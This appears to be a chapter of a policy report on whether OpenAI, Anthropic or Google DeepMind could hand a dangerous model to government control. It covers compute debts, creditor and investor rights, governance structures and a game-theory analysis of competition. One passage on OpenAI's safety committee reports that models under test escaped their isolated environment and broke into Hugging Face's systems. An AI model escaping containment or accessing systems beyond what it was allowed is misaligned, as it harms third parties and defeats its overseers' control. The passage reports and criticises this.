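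But Anthropic has committed to spend much more money than it has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts its planned cloud computing purchases at at least $475 billion, and its total commitments at up to $750 billion including chip leases. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, under commitments in an amended filing, Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about four years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion.

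Some of the promises are easier to get out of. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay about $3.75 billion during the notice period, rather than nearly $45 billion over the full term.

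Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If officials took control of its models and stopped selling them, the revenue could disappear within weeks, while the company's largest bills continued for years. A government that took over the whole business would inherit those bills, much as the US government covered AT&T's losses in 1918. If it took only the models, it might bankrupt the company that had to maintain them.

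Lenders and suppliers would also react to a fall in revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes contracts that Anthropic published with its filing. The chipmaker Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in debt notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes charge 9% interest a year, or 13% if issued during a "breach period", and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic might miss if it gave up its best model.

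If a company gives away an asset or sells it for less than it is worth, and cannot pay its debts as a result, US bankruptcy law can let creditors recover the asset or its value, even if the company is a public benefit corporation. A developer with enormous financial commitments could easily be unable to pay its debts after giving away a valuable system. Selling the system at a fair price would be much safer, because the developer could use the cash to repay creditors.

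Many of these suppliers are also investors. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). The shares that Anthropic sold to its business partners in November normally carry no votes, so they give the partners little say over a handover, and less than the partners' contracts do.

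Partners may have rights to the models as well. Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If a partner had rights to a model, a public body that took it over would have to buy out those rights or let the partner keep using the model.

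### Staff and the stock market

Employees at these companies receive much of their pay in shares, so a gift to the government would cost them money too. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for staff and cloud partners with a stake in future profits, and argues that companies protected their boards from ordinary investors but left the boards exposed to this group. OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive and then reinstated him after they threatened to leave for Microsoft.

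Employees care about more than money. Some of those who spoke to Mills wanted training to stop, and they might support a handover even if they lost money by it. But a board would need employees to stay and run the system under public control, and it would have little to offer them once their shares had lost their value.

A stock-market listing adds a different pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments. A small shareholder who dislikes a harmful but profitable takeover may still sell to the bidder, because one person's shares will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep their jobs then raise profits themselves before a bidder can promise to do so. This theory applies only partly to Anthropic, because the founders' votes protect it from a hostile takeover. A falling share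 price would still hurt staff and make it harder to raise money.

Listed companies must generally disclose a major agreement within four business days, so a board could not easily test a transfer to public control in private for a few months and then reverse it.

### The price of control

The loss to shareholders depends on what the government pays. For the government to get a 5% stake in OpenAI, the kind of stake the company has offered, the board would issue new shares, because it cannot give away shares that belong to other people. If the government paid nothing, the company would still be worth $852 billion, its March valuation, but the existing owners would hold only 95% of it and would lose $42.6 billion.

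If the government paid for its shares, the cash would go into the company and raise its value. After a payment of P billion dollars, the existing owners would hold 95% of a company worth $(852 + P) billion, so they would lose $(42.6 − 0.95P) billion. They would lose nothing if the government paid $44.8 billion, the market price of the new shares, and $21.3 billion if it paid half that.

Buying the whole company is simpler, because the government would pay the owners directly.

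| Terms | Payment for 5% | Owners' loss | Payment for the whole company | Owners' loss | Who could block a full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | $0 | $42.6 billion | $0 | $852 billion | Directors, shareholders by vote or lawsuit, creditors |
| Half price | $22.4 billion | $21.3 billion | $426 billion | $426 billion | The same, plus Congress by refusing the money |
| Market price | $44.8 billion | $0 | $852 billion | $0 | Directors, shareholders by vote, Congress |

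Microsoft and other investors, OpenAI's staff, and its nonprofit foundation would bear the losses. In a sale at market price, taxpayers would pay instead, and Congress would be the most likely obstacle. Shareholders might still hold out for a premium.

These figures date quickly. By December OpenAI was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026), which would raise the value of a 5% stake to $62.5 billion. Anthropic's offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), so a 5% stake would be worth $75 billion.

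The size of a stake is also a poor measure of what giving up control would cost a company's owners. Suppose OpenAI gave the government a binding veto over releases, and investors expected the delays to reduce the company's value by 10%. The owners would lose $85.2 billion, twice what they would lose by giving the government a 5% stake. If investors expected a 2% reduction, the owners would lose $17 billion, and the veto would be cheaper than the stake. So if a company expects officials to veto releases often, it has a financial reason to offer the government shares instead.

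### Whether warnings to investors would protect the board

One reply is that investors in these companies knew what they were buying. OpenAI used to advise investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and capped the profits of some, including Microsoft, at up to 100 times their investment. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes on its cover page the duty to balance profit against the company's mission. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeated the description the day before the company set its share price.

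The filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of a catastrophic accident that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A shareholder who had read this could hardly claim surprise if the board later decided that a model was too dangerous to keep.

A warning to investors mainly protects a company from the charge that it misled them. It doesn't release directors from the duties they owe those investors afterwards, and it cannot replace a shareholder vote. It also would not bind creditors who never agreed to put the mission ahead of repayment. OpenAI's old warning is even weaker because the company has since replaced the structure it came with.

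The warnings would help most in a dispute over how the board balanced the three interests. Even then, shareholders could reply that they had accepted lower profits, not the loss of everything. Giving away the whole business would give their financial interests no weight, so it would be hard to call the decision a balance. The directors could answer that the shares would be worthless after a catastrophe anyway, but they would have to show why locking the model away was not enough. Evidence that someone was about to steal the model, or that only the government could contain it, would be much more persuasive than a general fear of AI.

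Anthropic's other statements might also count against the board. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads it as ruling out most of Amodei's proposed slowdown unless the whole industry takes part. Investors could say they relied on the filing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Investors instead paid $83 a share, above the company's estimate of $70 to $78, so they evidently did not expect the board to give the business away.

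A board that wanted a handover to survive a court challenge would do better to rely on preparation than on the prospectus. It could record the evidence of danger, take independent advice and hold a vote even if the law did not clearly require one. It could also ask the government to pay something for the system and take over the computing contracts. That would answer the creditors' strongest objection but would probably require money from Congress.

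## Governance structures meant to put a mission above profit

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected that investors might one day object to a costly safety decision. Both companies therefore gave power over the board to a body meant to consider more than profit, which is a nonprofit at OpenAI and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic. Neither body has a duty to give a dangerous system to a government. Whether either could do so depends on who can order a transfer, who can stop one, and how well these powers have worked in practice.

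### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This sounds like an offer to give up control. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

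This stop-and-assist clause would not have required OpenAI to give a government anything. It benefits a rival project and is triggered by that rival's progress, not by the danger of OpenAI's own models. A public project could qualify, but only if it was already close to AGI and OpenAI approved of its values. The clause would not apply if OpenAI were in the lead with a dangerous system. It would also be hard to apply when several companies are within months of one another, because no project would clearly be first.

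OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause, and it is unclear whether the promise still stands. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) required the new company to publish the Charter as the principles it would follow. But the Charter is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, and the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, argues that it would be legally binding only if it were.

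Six months later, Altman (2026) published a new list of commitments, *Our principles*, that left out the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI whether it remained committed to the clause.

Unlike the clause, the new principles mention governments. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI would pause for this joint work, then carry on with its own systems. According to Euronews, Altman also wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this has a reason to refuse to hand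 AGI over to a government, as well as to a rival.

### Capped profits and the AGI clause

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it decided it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019).

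OpenAI's investors and staff signed documents accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. When the interests of investors and staff conflicted with the mission, only directors without a financial stake could vote. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors received nothing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later explained that the cap on returns was meant to remove the temptation to chase unlimited profit by deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

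On paper, OpenAI was best placed to give up a system in 2019, when a few directors with no shares could have made the decision and the investors had agreed in advance to bear the loss.

Under its original agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft could sell products based on OpenAI's technology, but its rights did not extend to AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit could therefore have kept an AGI off the market, or given it to someone else, without buying out Microsoft, its largest partner. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare this too early.

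The weak point was the definition of AGI. The Charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which leaves plenty of room for argument. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a press report that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A model that could shut down a country's electricity grid would not count as AGI unless it could also generate those profits.

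OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) announced two rounds of changes, which ended the clause.

| Version | Who decided whether AGI existed | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | OpenAI | No commercial rights to AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an independent panel of experts | Rights to models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI; its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel confirmed AGI |
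| April 2026 | No longer matters for the payments | Rights until 2032, but no longer exclusive; share of revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit |

Microsoft's rights are no longer exclusive under the 2026 version of its agreement with OpenAI, so OpenAI could license a model to a government without breaking its promise to Microsoft. But Microsoft's own licence would still be an obstacle to sole public control before 2032.

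### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board had no shareholders to satisfy and no duty to make a profit. One director later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that the company had two interim chief executives in that time. The first, chief technology officer Mira Murati, worked to bring him back. Her replacement, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft offered to hire them all.

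The consumer group Public Citizen points out that employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his departure put a planned sale of their shares at risk. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that outside investors were pulling out of such sales and considering writing OpenAI's shares down to zero. A sale went ahead in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft also had leverage. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

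Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats. They had clear legal authority to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff and computers. Transferring OpenAI's main system to a government would have been even harder for a board in that position, because it would have permanently destroyed the value of the employees' shares.

The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman is strong evidence that it could not impose a decision on a hostile chief executive and workforce, but weaker evidence about a handover that the chief executive proposed. The board gave the staff little explanation, and nobody had shown them a dangerous model. More of them might have sided with the board if it could have proved that a model was about to escape, especially if the chief executive agreed. Employees who admired Altman might also have backed him even without shares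 to sell.

### What the 2025 recapitalisation left in place

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. The nonprofit would have owned a minority of the shares and given money to health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that control over AGI was so central to the nonprofit's charitable purpose that the directors would breach their legal duties by giving it up.

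The Attorneys General of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had the power to object to OpenAI's recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice announced the end of its review, which had taken more than a year, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). By then OpenAI had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and both officials let the deal go ahead.

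| | 2019 structure | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Manages it | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and approves safety decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No special right |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |

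According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time. It also has the right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold in 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution.

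Under the agreement with California, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets, so the Foundation could probably block the transfer of an important model. If the handover amounted to a change of control, the Foundation would also have to give California's Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before consenting.

The agreement also bars OpenAI's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the law on public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance profit against the mission. If handing a model to a government counted as a safety decision, the board would not have to justify the shareholders' losses. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would count, because OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety decision.

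The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk limits would allow it, but the agreement does not let the committee transfer the model to anyone else.

The shareholders' only direct way to resist is to remove company directors, which takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes followed the October 2025 holdings, removing a director without the Foundation's support would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes. Microsoft would have to agree, because the remaining shareholders hold only 47% of the total. The Foundation would then choose the replacements, so a determined Foundation could outlast the shareholders.

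The critics doubt that the Foundation would be so determined. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the two boards were virtually identical and that their members largely deferred to Altman. Only Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

OpenAI answers that the shared membership avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. Its *Built to benefit everyone* called the result the industry's "strongest representation of mission-focused governance". The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked for the US government, to its board and safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, which partly addresses the critics' complaint.

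Kolter testified in 2026 that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. These delays are better evidence than any charter that OpenAI will accept some commercial cost for safety, although a delay costs far less than handing a system to public control.

The committee's record is less reassuring on models that OpenAI has not released. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. The committee cannot decide who should control a dangerous model if it learns of the danger too late, and OpenAI has not revealed whether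 the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members all serve part-time, had any staff of its own for this work.

Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now runs a rival, asked a court to decide whether the company's restructuring had breached a charitable trust. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found he had filed his claims too late, so it did not decide that question.

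### Anthropic's trustees, founders and staff

Anthropic, which never had a nonprofit parent, gave power over its board to a trust. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it explained that it wanted directors to balance profit against the public benefit when their decisions would have effects far beyond the company.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers' account in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a trust that exists to achieve a purpose, whereas most trusts are run for the benefit of particular people. Its five trustees would at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and finally three. They would also receive advance notice of certain major actions by the board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another.

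Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic divided its shares into five classes. Only one was for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | Normally none | Yes |
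| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Trust's powers have no end date, but when Anthropic created the Trust, it allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change them without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing to mean that, after the changes made for the listing, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together.

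### A vote to give up Anthropic's most dangerous model

Suppose Anthropic's researchers conclude that an unreleased model is too dangerous for any company to keep. The US government agrees to take it over, and Anthropic would delete its own copy.

The trustees might favour the transfer, but they could not order it, because their Class T shares carry no vote on general business. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Any new directors would owe their duties to the company and would have to decide for themselves.

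The board would then vote. If it had five members, the three chosen by the Trust could approve the transfer against the wishes of the other two. Company law might allow the board to proceed without further approval if the model were not substantially all of the company's assets.

If the law did require a shareholder vote, the founders would decide the result. Their company would cast its 50.1% as a block, so the seven would have to settle any disagreement within the company first.

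Founders who lost a board vote could also ask employees to help them change the Trust's powers. That would take time, while engineers could move the model's weights in hours, so the outcome would depend heavily on which happened first.

| Directors chosen by the Trust | Founders | If the board can decide alone | If shareholders must vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
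| For | Against | Goes ahead, unless founders and staff change the Trust first | Fails |
| Against | For | Fails, unless founders and staff change the Trust | Fails, unless founders and staff change the Trust |
| Against | Against | Fails | Fails |

A handover would therefore be easy only if the trustees' directors and the founders agreed to it. The trustees could force a handover without the founders' agreement in only one case, and they would have to act quickly.

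The threat of lawsuits would also make the trustees more cautious about a transfer. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. Those shareholders would have good reason to complain if the trustees helped give away the company's best model, but are unlikely to complain if the trustees tolerate a dangerous strategy that is profitable.

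The Trust has not yet faced a public dispute like the one that tested OpenAI's board in November 2023. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees of that kind might remove a dishonest chief executive but hesitate to give up a model.

Google DeepMind has no such structure. It is a division of Alphabet, a listed company, and no trust or nonprofit has authority over Alphabet's board. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more legal independence, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's directors would decide whether to hand over a model. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shareholder votes through special shares, so they could replace directors whose decision they opposed.

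Alphabet's board has less legal freedom than the other two to put the public first. But Alphabet might find a handover easier to afford, because its advertising business would preserve most of the value of its employees' shares.

### Whether profit wears these structures down

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that both OpenAI and Anthropic will move toward maximising profit, whatever their founders intended. It predicts that the pressure will come less from ordinary investors than from employees and suppliers who own shares, who can cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power.

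OpenAI fits the prediction well. Since 2019 it has given up the cap on profits and the nonprofit's management of the business and special authority over AGI. Gioino (2026) found in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company had also dropped the word "safely" from the statement. Each change made a voluntary handover less likely or removed a promise that someone could have used to argue for one.

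It is clearer that OpenAI moved toward profit than why it did. Ordinary investors seem to have mattered more than the chapter's argument suggests. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* cites reports that investors in two funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. Altman gave a different reason for ending its profit cap, saying the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI. The chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened inside OpenAI in 2023 is speculative.

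OpenAI's December 2024 proposal would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, but two elected Attorneys General helped restore part of that control. They had authority to intervene because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic did not, so no Attorney General has the same authority over its Trust.

Anthropic is harder to judge. The chapter predicted in 2025 that the company would drift, and its founders have since strengthened their protection against outside shareholders. But the Class E shares give employees a formal say, and the chapter identifies employees with valuable shares as a main source of the pressure to drift. To protect their wealth, employees could help the founders overrule trustees who favoured a handover. If they were frightened by what they had built, they could refuse to help, and the Trust would survive.

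The thesis is difficult to disprove, because almost any concession to investors can count as drift. A company might also change its rules because it needs money to stay in business, or because its leaders sincerely change their minds. The reason matters less for a forecast than the trend does. OpenAI made its 2019 promises when it had about 100 people and little revenue to lose, so they are poor evidence of what a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars will do.

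The chapter considers ways to slow the drift, such as tying employees' shares to safety targets or issuing bonds that a company need not repay if it keeps to its mission. Such a bond could in principle reward a handover by cancelling the debt when a public body took control. The difficulty is finding enough lenders who would accept not being repaid.

### Whether founder control makes a handover easier

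Concentrated control usually looks like an obstacle to a public handover, because founders who like power can refuse to give it up. But it can also make a handover easier, because fewer groups can block the decision.

Suppose a transfer needs the support of four groups, such as the directors, a nonprofit, the staff and a major partner, and each has a 70% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, all four will agree only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If the founders alone could decide, with the same chance of agreeing, the figure would be 70%. In practice the groups would influence one another, so the gap would be smaller.

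Anthropic's founders could not quite decide on a handover alone, since the Trust chooses most of the directors. But they could win a shareholder vote, and because they run the company, they would avoid the split between the board and the chief executive that led to the defeat of OpenAI's directors in 2023. Staff are also more likely to accept a sacrifice when leaders they chose to follow ask for it than when directors they hardly know do.

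The founders' own money would be a weaker obstacle than it seems. Lichtenberg reports that each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and that they can do so without losing their votes. If a handover halved the value of a founder's $10 billion of shares, the founder would lose $1 billion of the $2 billion kept for personal use, and charities would lose $4 billion. A founder who hoped to do a great deal of good with that $4 billion might still hesitate.

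The founders could also use their controlling share to block a handover, and the government would then have to persuade them or seize that share. The result therefore depends on what seven people believe about the danger and about the government that would receive the model. OpenAI's arrangement depends on more people, but most of them sit on both boards and some got their seats because of the events of 2023.

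The founders' control ends once the number of them in their holding company has been below three for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. A government seeking a transfer would then deal with trustees who had no shares to lose but might have less influence than the founders over the engineers.

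## Why competition discourages a handover by one company alone

Suppose everyone who controls a developer agrees that its best model is too dangerous for a private company to keep. If they hand it over while a competitor keeps a similar model, their company loses its business and the public is still exposed to the competitor's model. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show how strong a reason this is against handing the model over alone.

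### A choice between two rivals

In a hypothetical case, two companies, A and B, have equally powerful systems. Each must choose between keeping control and handing it to a public body, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative. They measure how good each result is for a company's leaders, counting money, influence and anything else they care about. A's score comes first.

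| | B keeps control | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 3, 3 | 10, 0 |
| A hands over | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

A company that holds control alone scores 10, because it has no private competitor left. If both keep control, they go on racing and score 3 each. If both hand over control, they give up a lot but no longer have to fear each other, so they score 6 each. A company that hands over control alone scores 0.

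If B keeps control of its system, A scores 3 by keeping control and 0 by handing over. If B hands over, A scores 10 by keeping control and 6 by handing over. A therefore does better by keeping control whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both keep control and score 3, although each would score 6 if both handed over. Trust would not help, because A would gain by keeping control even if it were certain B would hand over. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the companies' position on slowing down.

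### How much danger would change the answer

These scores leave out the danger. Suppose each system in private hands creates an expected loss of d for the leaders of both companies, equal to the probability that the system causes a catastrophe multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be for them. Suppose also that public control removes this loss. If both companies keep control, each scores 3 − 2d. If A hands over alone, it scores 0 − d, because B's system is still dangerous.

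A does better by handing over alone than by not handing over when −d is greater than 3 − 2d, that is, when d is greater than 3. If B has already handed over, A gets 6 by following and 10 − d by not following, so it follows only when d is greater than 4.

| Expected loss from each private system (d) | Both keep | A keeps alone | A hands over alone | Both hand over | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
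| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 6 | Keep |
| 2 | −1 | 8 | −2 | 6 | Keep |
| 3.5 | −4 | 6.5 | −3.5 | 6 | The opposite of B's choice |
| 5 | −7 | 5 | −5 | 6 | Hand over |

When d is 2, both companies keep control and score −1, although they could have scored 6. When d is 3.5, A should hand over if B won't, but would much rather B went first. Both may then wait, and while they do, the danger is the same as if they had refused.

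The threshold applies to the danger that a company's own handover would remove, which may be a small part of the total. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. If that outcome would be a loss of 100 to a company's leaders on the same scale, ten times the value of sole control, the total expected loss is 10 to 25. When rivals keep control, a handover is worthwhile only if it reduces that loss by more than 3, which is 30% of the total at Amodei's lower figure and 12% at his higher one.

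A company with one equal rival might remove half the danger by handing over its system, which is more than enough to justify doing so. One of ten equal companies might remove a tenth, which is too little even at the higher figure. If any one uncontrolled system could cause the disaster, removing one of several would hardly help. The figure of 100 is a guess, and leaders who thought extinction was far worse than that would hand over their systems for a smaller reduction in risk.

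### What the numbers assume

The dilemma depends on leaders valuing control for its own sake. If sole control were worth 5 to them instead of 10, A would prefer to hand over once it knew that B would, and a reliable promise from each side would be enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) implies that the company has preferences like these. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it warned that the incentive to cheat would be "enormous", because whoever continued in secret could inherit the lead. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, so a company could not rely on its rivals' promises alone.

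Sole control may also be worth less than it seems. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, which argues against building such systems, points out that a winner would have to stop everyone else from catching up. A company that could not do that would hold sole control only temporarily.

The result changes if one company is less careful than the other. Suppose A's system carries an expected loss of 2 and B's carries 6. A's handover would remove only 2, so A keeps control. B's would remove 6, so B should hand over its system even if A doesn't. But B's leaders probably don't think of themselves as careless, and the safer a company believes its system is, the less reason it has to hand it over alone.

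Amodei goes further and argues that Anthropic's example makes the whole industry safer. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then usually take more interest in it. If this effect is large, Anthropic's departure could increase the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and thinks its race to superintelligence makes others race too. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example without leading, though a less powerful one.

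The calculation also counts only the leaders' own losses. Suppose each private system imposed an expected loss of 1 on each company's leaders and 100 on everyone else. Both companies would still keep control, and the public would bear nearly all the risk. Making companies liable for the harm they cause would shift some of that risk back to them, but a company cannot pay for damage greater than everything it owns. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to preserve liability, though neither thinks it is enough.

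Most public discussion concerns a company that pauses alone and so falls behind. In a handover, a public body that received the system along with the company's staff and computers could continue the work, so the country need not lose its lead. From the public's point of view, competition is therefore a weaker objection to a handover than to a pause, even though the company itself still scores 0.

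A handover is harder to reverse than a pause in training, however, because a company may never get its system back if a rival cheats. Dividing the transfer into stages would reduce this risk. If A handed over a tenth of its control and waited for B to do the same, it would risk about 0.3 at each stage instead of 3 all at once. Each side would need a way to check what the other had given up.

### A rule that binds every developer

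If the state required both companies to hand over, neither could be left with 0 by handing over alone. Each would get 6 with the law and 3 without it, so both should support the law even though neither would hand over without it. A penalty for keeping control could have the same effect. If the penalty were greater than 4, each company would do better to hand over whatever its rival did.

Amodei's plan would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and he compares them to banking supervisors. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them.

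The companies cannot easily make a binding rule for themselves. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Felstead (2026) argues that it might prevent a coordinated pause even if everyone could verify it. Antitrust law does not prevent a company from stopping alone, because that requires no agreement, but stopping alone is the choice that scores worst. Amodei wants government support for legally difficult kinds of coordination. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A statute could avoid much of this dispute, because companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement among themselves.

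AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. Domestic rules could be quicker to pass and would end the dilemma between American companies, but they would not bind a developer in China.

### How many months a handover would buy

Controlling a system matters less once someone else has built an equally capable one. Axios reports that downloadable Chinese models are closing the gap with the leading American ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the best downloadable model is three to six months behind the best public models whose weights companies keep private.

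On that assumption, if a company handed over its best public model in December 2026, a model of similar ability would become available for anyone to download between March and June 2027. No public body could then take control of that model, because nobody could recall every copy. Handing over an unreleased model would delay the danger for longer, because the assumed gap is measured from models that the public can use. But even that handover would not delay the danger if another American company already had an equally good model.

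In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. With a gap of three to six months, a handover by one company would provide much less time. A few months could still be valuable for a specific job, such as repairing software. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important systems within weeks, and that repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. Defenders with exclusive use of such a model for even three months could fix many flaws before attackers had an equivalent.

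A law that froze every American developer would leave foreign ones free to continue. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, their downloadable models would match the frozen American public models within three to six months. They might slow down, however, because they would have fewer new American products and published methods to learn from. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety, and he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. A lead of three to six months would not cover a slowdown of a year or two. Unless unreleased American models are much further ahead, his plan depends on restraining Chinese developers or reaching an agreement with their government.

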